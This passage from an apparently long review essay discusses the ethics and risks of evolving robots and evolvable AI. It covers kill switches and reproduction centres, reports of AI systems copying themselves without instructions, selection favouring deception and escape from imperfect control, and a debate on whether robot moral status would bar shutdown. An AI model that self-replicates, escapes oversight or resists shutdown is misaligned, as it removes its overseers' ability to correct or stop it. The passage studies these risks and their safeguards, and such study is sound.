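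In reply, they point out that following a procedure does not guarantee understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, the robustness of its software and the training of its operators. Official rules cannot ensure that a busy commander will judge all of this correctly. The plant manager could also have followed every rule without knowing that the robots were dangerous near ladders. The coin is a poor comparison too, because someone who tosses a coin knows both possible results.

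The law could still make the plant's owner pay for the technician's injuries, since some forms of liability require little more than having caused the harm. Blame and criminal punishment usually require more knowledge and control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that imposing them otherwise may be unfair and hard to enforce. The gap is therefore real for blame, but careful organisation could often prevent it. Even full control would not make the robots safe, because someone who deliberately bred dangerous robots could satisfy both conditions.

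### What people might owe to the robots

Eiben and colleagues end by asking whether evolving robots might themselves need protection from people. They suggest that people may come to see these robots as artificial life, because they reproduce, move, consume energy and result from evolution as well as human design. People might then feel obligations towards them, as they do towards whales, dolphins, dogs and cats. These obligations might extend to the whole population and its continued evolution.

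"Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns" is mostly about what people may feel towards evolving robots, rather than what they owe them. Küçükuncular similarly distinguishes a robot's moral status, which plausibly depends on whether it has conscious experiences, from the way people treat it. Claims about status need unusually strong evidence, whereas researchers can study treatment by observing people. People's feelings can matter morally even if the robot has none. A manufacturer that knows its customers will become attached to a robot has a duty not to exploit them, but it owes that duty to the customers, not to the robot.

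Reproduction and evolution are weak grounds for moral status. Bacteria reproduce and evolve, yet few people think it is wrong to kill them. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher finds it implausible that machines would gain moral status merely because they were made by imitating mutation and selection. He thinks behaviour matters more.

Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves much like a being that already has significant moral status, people should give it the same status. He allows that consciousness may be what ultimately matters, but argues that people can only infer another being's experiences from its behaviour. If yelping and recoiling are good enough evidence of pain in a dog, it would be inconsistent to dismiss the same behaviour in a robot just because it is a machine. Nyholm, who co-wrote the review, and Lily Frank had argued that what goes on "on the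 inside" matters greatly to the ethics of relationships with robots, a view Danaher explicitly rejects.

The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson opposes making robots that resemble persons. Danaher associates her with the objection that such robots deceive people by imitating the outward signs of a mind. He replies that only further behaviour can expose a deception. For example, you would have reason to doubt a friend's limp if you saw them running the next day, but not if they limped everywhere.

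Evolution makes both Bryson's advice and Danaher's approach harder to apply. A designer can follow Bryson by leaving out cries and pleading eyes. In a breeding programme, these features could evolve without anyone designing them, so the operators would have to watch for them and select against them. Danaher's approach faces a different problem, since a cry might spread simply because operators spare robots that cry. The cry would then be much weaker evidence of pain. Testing the robot in many different situations, as Danaher recommends, would help, but selection could also favour robots that behave consistently across those situations.

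If some evolved robots had moral status, people would need a good reason to switch them off. Danaher suggests that there may be a duty not to damage a robot, erase its memories or switch it off without an overriding moral justification. A robot's attack on people would provide that justification, but it is much less clear that the possibility of dangerous descendants would justify switching off a harmless robot. Moral status would therefore make it hardest to justify the shutdowns that could prevent harm before it happened.

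Stopping evolving robots from reproducing is different from terminating them. Eiben and colleagues blur this difference when they discuss the kill switch and ask whether terminating the robots is more like switching off a machine or killing a living being. The switch at the reproduction centre would prevent births without ending any robot's existence. Many people who accept that they have duties to cats and dogs still have them neutered. Anyone who thinks it wrong to halt the robots' reproduction would have to argue that people owe something to the robot species or to its evolution, a possibility that Eiben and colleagues raise but do not defend.

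Moral status would also raise problems long before anyone tried to switch a robot off. Danaher thinks people may have to take seriously a duty of "procreative beneficence" towards robots, which would concern the robots they choose to create. Under Eiben's procedure, engineers dismantle every robot that fails the test at the end of infancy. If those robots had the moral status of animals, the engineers would need to justify each dismantling.

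## Who has used the paper, and how its concerns compare with events since

Two later works are known to cite the review by Eiben and colleagues. One adopts almost the whole argument, and the other cites it for a single point about the technology. Neither contains a sustained critique, but two works are too few to show what specialists think. The review's records at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and Utrecht University give no citation count.

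Maternowska, who works at the AGH University in Kraków, adopts the argument in a management journal. She sees second-order engineering as taking older worries about AI to a new level, repeats the three risks and recommends the same three safeguards. She is more hopeful than the review about meaningful human control, which she presents as a comprehensive answer to responsibility gaps. She also departs slightly from the review by writing that robots may "want" to exploit people's feelings, since the review's worry about likeable robots does not depend on the robots' intentions.

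The other citing work, Saad Saoud's *Machine Zygote* (2026), is technical. It cites the review for its description of digital genotypes that software recombines and turns into new bodies. Saad Saoud's experiment, run entirely in simulation, crossed four founders in every combination, produced 640 offspring and measured six traits, such as speed, before the newborns had learned anything. Both parents influenced five of the six traits. Saad Saoud then replayed 60 matings with the same random mutations but a different mother or father. Replacing a parent changed those five traits more than new mutations in the original parent did.

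These results bear on the review's concerns, although Saad Saoud does not pursue the connection. When two of the founders were crossed, 15 per cent of the offspring had speeds outside the range of both pure-bred lines, compared with about 1 per cent of the pure-bred offspring. A reproduction centre therefore could not assume that a child would fall between two well-understood parents. But if the centre had logged every genotype, engineers could replay a mating in the same way to find which parent passed on a harmful trait.

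Eiben later returned to the subject with Nitschke in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, which again recommends a reproduction centre. It also describes AutoFac, a proposed mobile factory that would build a generation of robots in a remote place, score them, and recycle them all into parts for the next generation. Recycling would keep the population from growing, but it would not correct a badly chosen score. The cycle could continue until the power ran out or the robots were perfectly adapted, and Nitschke and Eiben do not explain who would decide to stop it sooner.

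### The forecast, five years on

According to the review, the first robots able to reproduce and evolve semi-autonomously were likely to appear within about a decade, by roughly 2031. In 2022, Nitschke and Eiben thought real robots could not yet do this, but they called the step "imminent". They thought 3D printing was still the main obstacle. To fulfil the forecast, a system would have to build robots largely by itself, give them heritable variation and choose parents based on how the real robots performed.

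Two projects from autumn 2026 each achieved part of this. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe robots they built that can assemble copies of themselves. The team includes Hod Lipson, who also worked on GOLEM and the Molecubes. The robots are made of identical modules, each with two motorised joints, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a "trilobite" and five make a "seal".

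A seal robot reproduces by walking to each of five loose modules and attaching it magnetically. The new modules fold into a second seal, and the two robots pull apart. A person steers the parent throughout with commands to step forward, turn left or turn right, and judges by eye whether a module has attached. The separation is pre-programmed. Zhang and colleagues report one successful demonstration with each body, after which the offspring could move independently. They have not tested whether an offspring can reproduce.

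These robots improve on the Molecubes in that their modules carry their own batteries and can lie scattered about. But the offspring are still exact copies, so these robots cannot evolve either. They also pose little risk of multiplying, because each new seal uses up five factory-made modules and needs a human driver.

In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evolved robots that handle objects, without specifying that they should have fingers or a palm. The designs varied widely, but the robots did not physically reproduce. Each genotype was a short list of numbers, which software turned into a body one part at a time, with up to five limbs and 25 joints. Each body then learned its task in simulation, and the best designs guided the search for the next generation. Guo and colleagues built several of the most successful robots by printing the parts and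 screwing in the motors.

The best design for turning objects had two working limbs and a third, very short one that did nothing. In simulation it completed a full turn every 1.7 seconds. The real robot took about 4.5 seconds per turn with unfamiliar objects, compared with 8.5 for the best earlier design. A robot evolved to pick things up succeeded 99 per cent of the time in simulation and about 80 per cent of the time in reality, where it was tested on 24 unfamiliar objects. The reality gap is still substantial, but these robots are far more capable than GOLEM, which could only crawl.

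As with GOLEM, however, the real robots' performance did not affect which designs reproduced. Guo and colleagues consider simulation necessary because physical evolution is "prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots". They give the Cambridge "mother robot" of 2015 as an example of what is affordable.

Another simulation gives a basis for estimating how long it would take to build the robots. In *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) evolved modular robots in populations of 200. Some populations had a learning period after birth and ran for 166 generations. Those without one needed about 2,500 generations, or 500,000 robots, to catch up. At Eiben's assumed rate of twelve hours per robot, a single fabricator would need about 685 years to build that many. With learning, the total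 falls to 33,200 robots and about 45 years. A real project would use a smaller population, as the Cambridge team did, but would then explore fewer designs.

Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, calls evolutionary robotics "robot husbandry" because people choose which robots breed. People also have to design the first generation by hand, and its descendants change little when there are few robots and few generations. Winfield therefore concludes that the experiments with the swimming Tadros could produce a better backbone but not the first one. This makes the review's concern about large, unexpected innovations less pressing for any physical system that people could afford today, though a cheap and fast fabricator would change that.

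Half the forecast period has passed. Evolved designs have improved greatly since 2021, but the 2026 projects have not closed the gap between using evolution to design robots and having real robots evolve. The forecast could still come true by 2031, but only if building a robot becomes much cheaper and needs much less human labour.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

Software does not face this obstacle, because computers can copy programs very easily. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026) that AI may soon become evolvable. They mean that an AI system's components, its learning rules and the conditions in which people use it could all undergo Darwinian evolution.

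The danger depends on whether AI evolves under human control (the breeder scenario) or without it (the ecosystem scenario). Developers already breed AI when they generate many versions of a prompt, test them on a benchmark and keep the best. An early example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody scored the programs, yet parasites evolved among them, followed by parasites of the parasites. Müller and colleagues argue that some current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

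Maarten Boudry argued in a PNAS reply that AI is domesticated, not feral. He condensed the reply from his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the main examples in the work he was answering. This system keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to rewrite one of them, and tests the new version. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, so it is still a breeder scenario.

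They disagree mainly about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues say that users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify openly available models, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, and that breeders' varied tastes make AI less likely to evolve in one dangerous direction. He adds that even criminals who breed AI for attacks are selecting for human purposes.

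Boudry is right that this is not blind selection, but that does not mean anyone is in control. Each breeder may control one line of AI, but nobody can halt all the others. In the review's terms, there is no single reproduction centre to shut down.

The two sides also disagree about whether selection for intelligence weakens control. Boudry says chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, however well it plays. An agent that can write code and use the internet has many more ways to get around its operators.

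Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding can go wrong, because testing a complex system cannot rule out rare, catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously in one situation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random situations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. Newborn robots at a reproduction centre would pose the same problem.

Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing genetics. That is true, but a fault in one dog usually affects few people, whereas a fault in a program may be present in every copy.

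Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that bans also do harm, citing the opposition to nuclear power that led to more deaths from air pollution. On urgency, Müller and colleagues note that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, which could lead to evolution but is not itself evolution.

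Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich had already conceded that superintelligent AI reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he expects any that escape to lead to a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of civilisation.

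### Selection in a simulated market

Breeding can also go wrong without any escape or rare failure. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the model's standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

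Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent that ran out of money left the population. The software then picked one of the five most profitable agents, had Claude rewrite its prompt with some variation, and gave the result to a new agent. No agent received feedback or knew the payment rules, so none could plan to exploit them.

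At the start, the average agent wrote about 310 tokens per answer. In the market that charged for tokens, such an agent would lose 210 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. Agents with terse prompts survived longer and left more descendants. By the last round, the average had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37 to 10 per cent. One evolved prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and others forbade any reasoning. In the market that punished mistakes, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent.

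Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a control in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy in the control rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The change was not statistically significant, but it may mean that Claude's rewriting tends to produce more careful prompts. Selection for cheap answers evidently outweighed any such tendency.

This experiment is a software example of maladaptation risk. The market rewarded brevity, and accuracy collapsed as a side effect because this model calculates better when it writes out its working. The experiment also shows the limits of controlling reproduction, since the researchers' software made every copy and the population still evolved to be nearly useless.

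Pilgrim and colleagues chose these two traits because researchers already knew they were linked, so the result should not have surprised anyone. A real customer would probably notice that nine answers out of ten were wrong. The danger is greater where people cannot easily check the work, or where nobody knows that two traits are linked. Robot traits could be similarly linked if, for example, the lightest bodies were also the most likely to break and leave sharp edges.

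### Controlling reproduction in software

Müller and colleagues propose the same main safeguard as the 2021 review. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". They also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage.

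The similarity does not prove that the review influenced them. Their reply to Boudry does not cite it, and neither do Pilgrim and colleagues. Anyone who worries about evolution is likely to think of controlling reproduction, as Eiben and others did in 2012.

The review considered it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the reproduction centre, whereas Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect control to select most strongly for escape, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Both may be right, the review about robots and Müller and colleagues about software. To reproduce, an escaped robot still needs motors, a processor and some way to assemble them, but an escaped program needs only another computer. Software may also evolve faster, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design without waiting for a useful mutation. The reproduction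 centre is therefore a better safeguard for robots than for software, which is now closer to needing one.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose that an assessor examine five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can create copies or new instances by itself
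- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it has ways of varying them, such as rewriting or merging
- whether rewards, benchmarks, markets or something else select among the versions
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

The simulated market has the first four properties, if the software running it counts as part of the system. But its agents could only submit an answer, so they were harmless. The robot colony that Eiben imagined on another planet would have all five. These questions distinguish a supervised breeding farm from an unsupervised colony more clearly than the review does, and they apply to both robots and software.

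Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep records of each system's lineage, similar to the logs of genotypes and family trees that the review suggests for robots. Their release rules would prohibit unsupervised self-deployment and require shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions and versions that developers can revoke. Although they call for measurable thresholds, most of these rules are prohibitions or design requirements. Rana and Singh do not say how much inherited change, or how many unsupervised copies, should trigger the controls.
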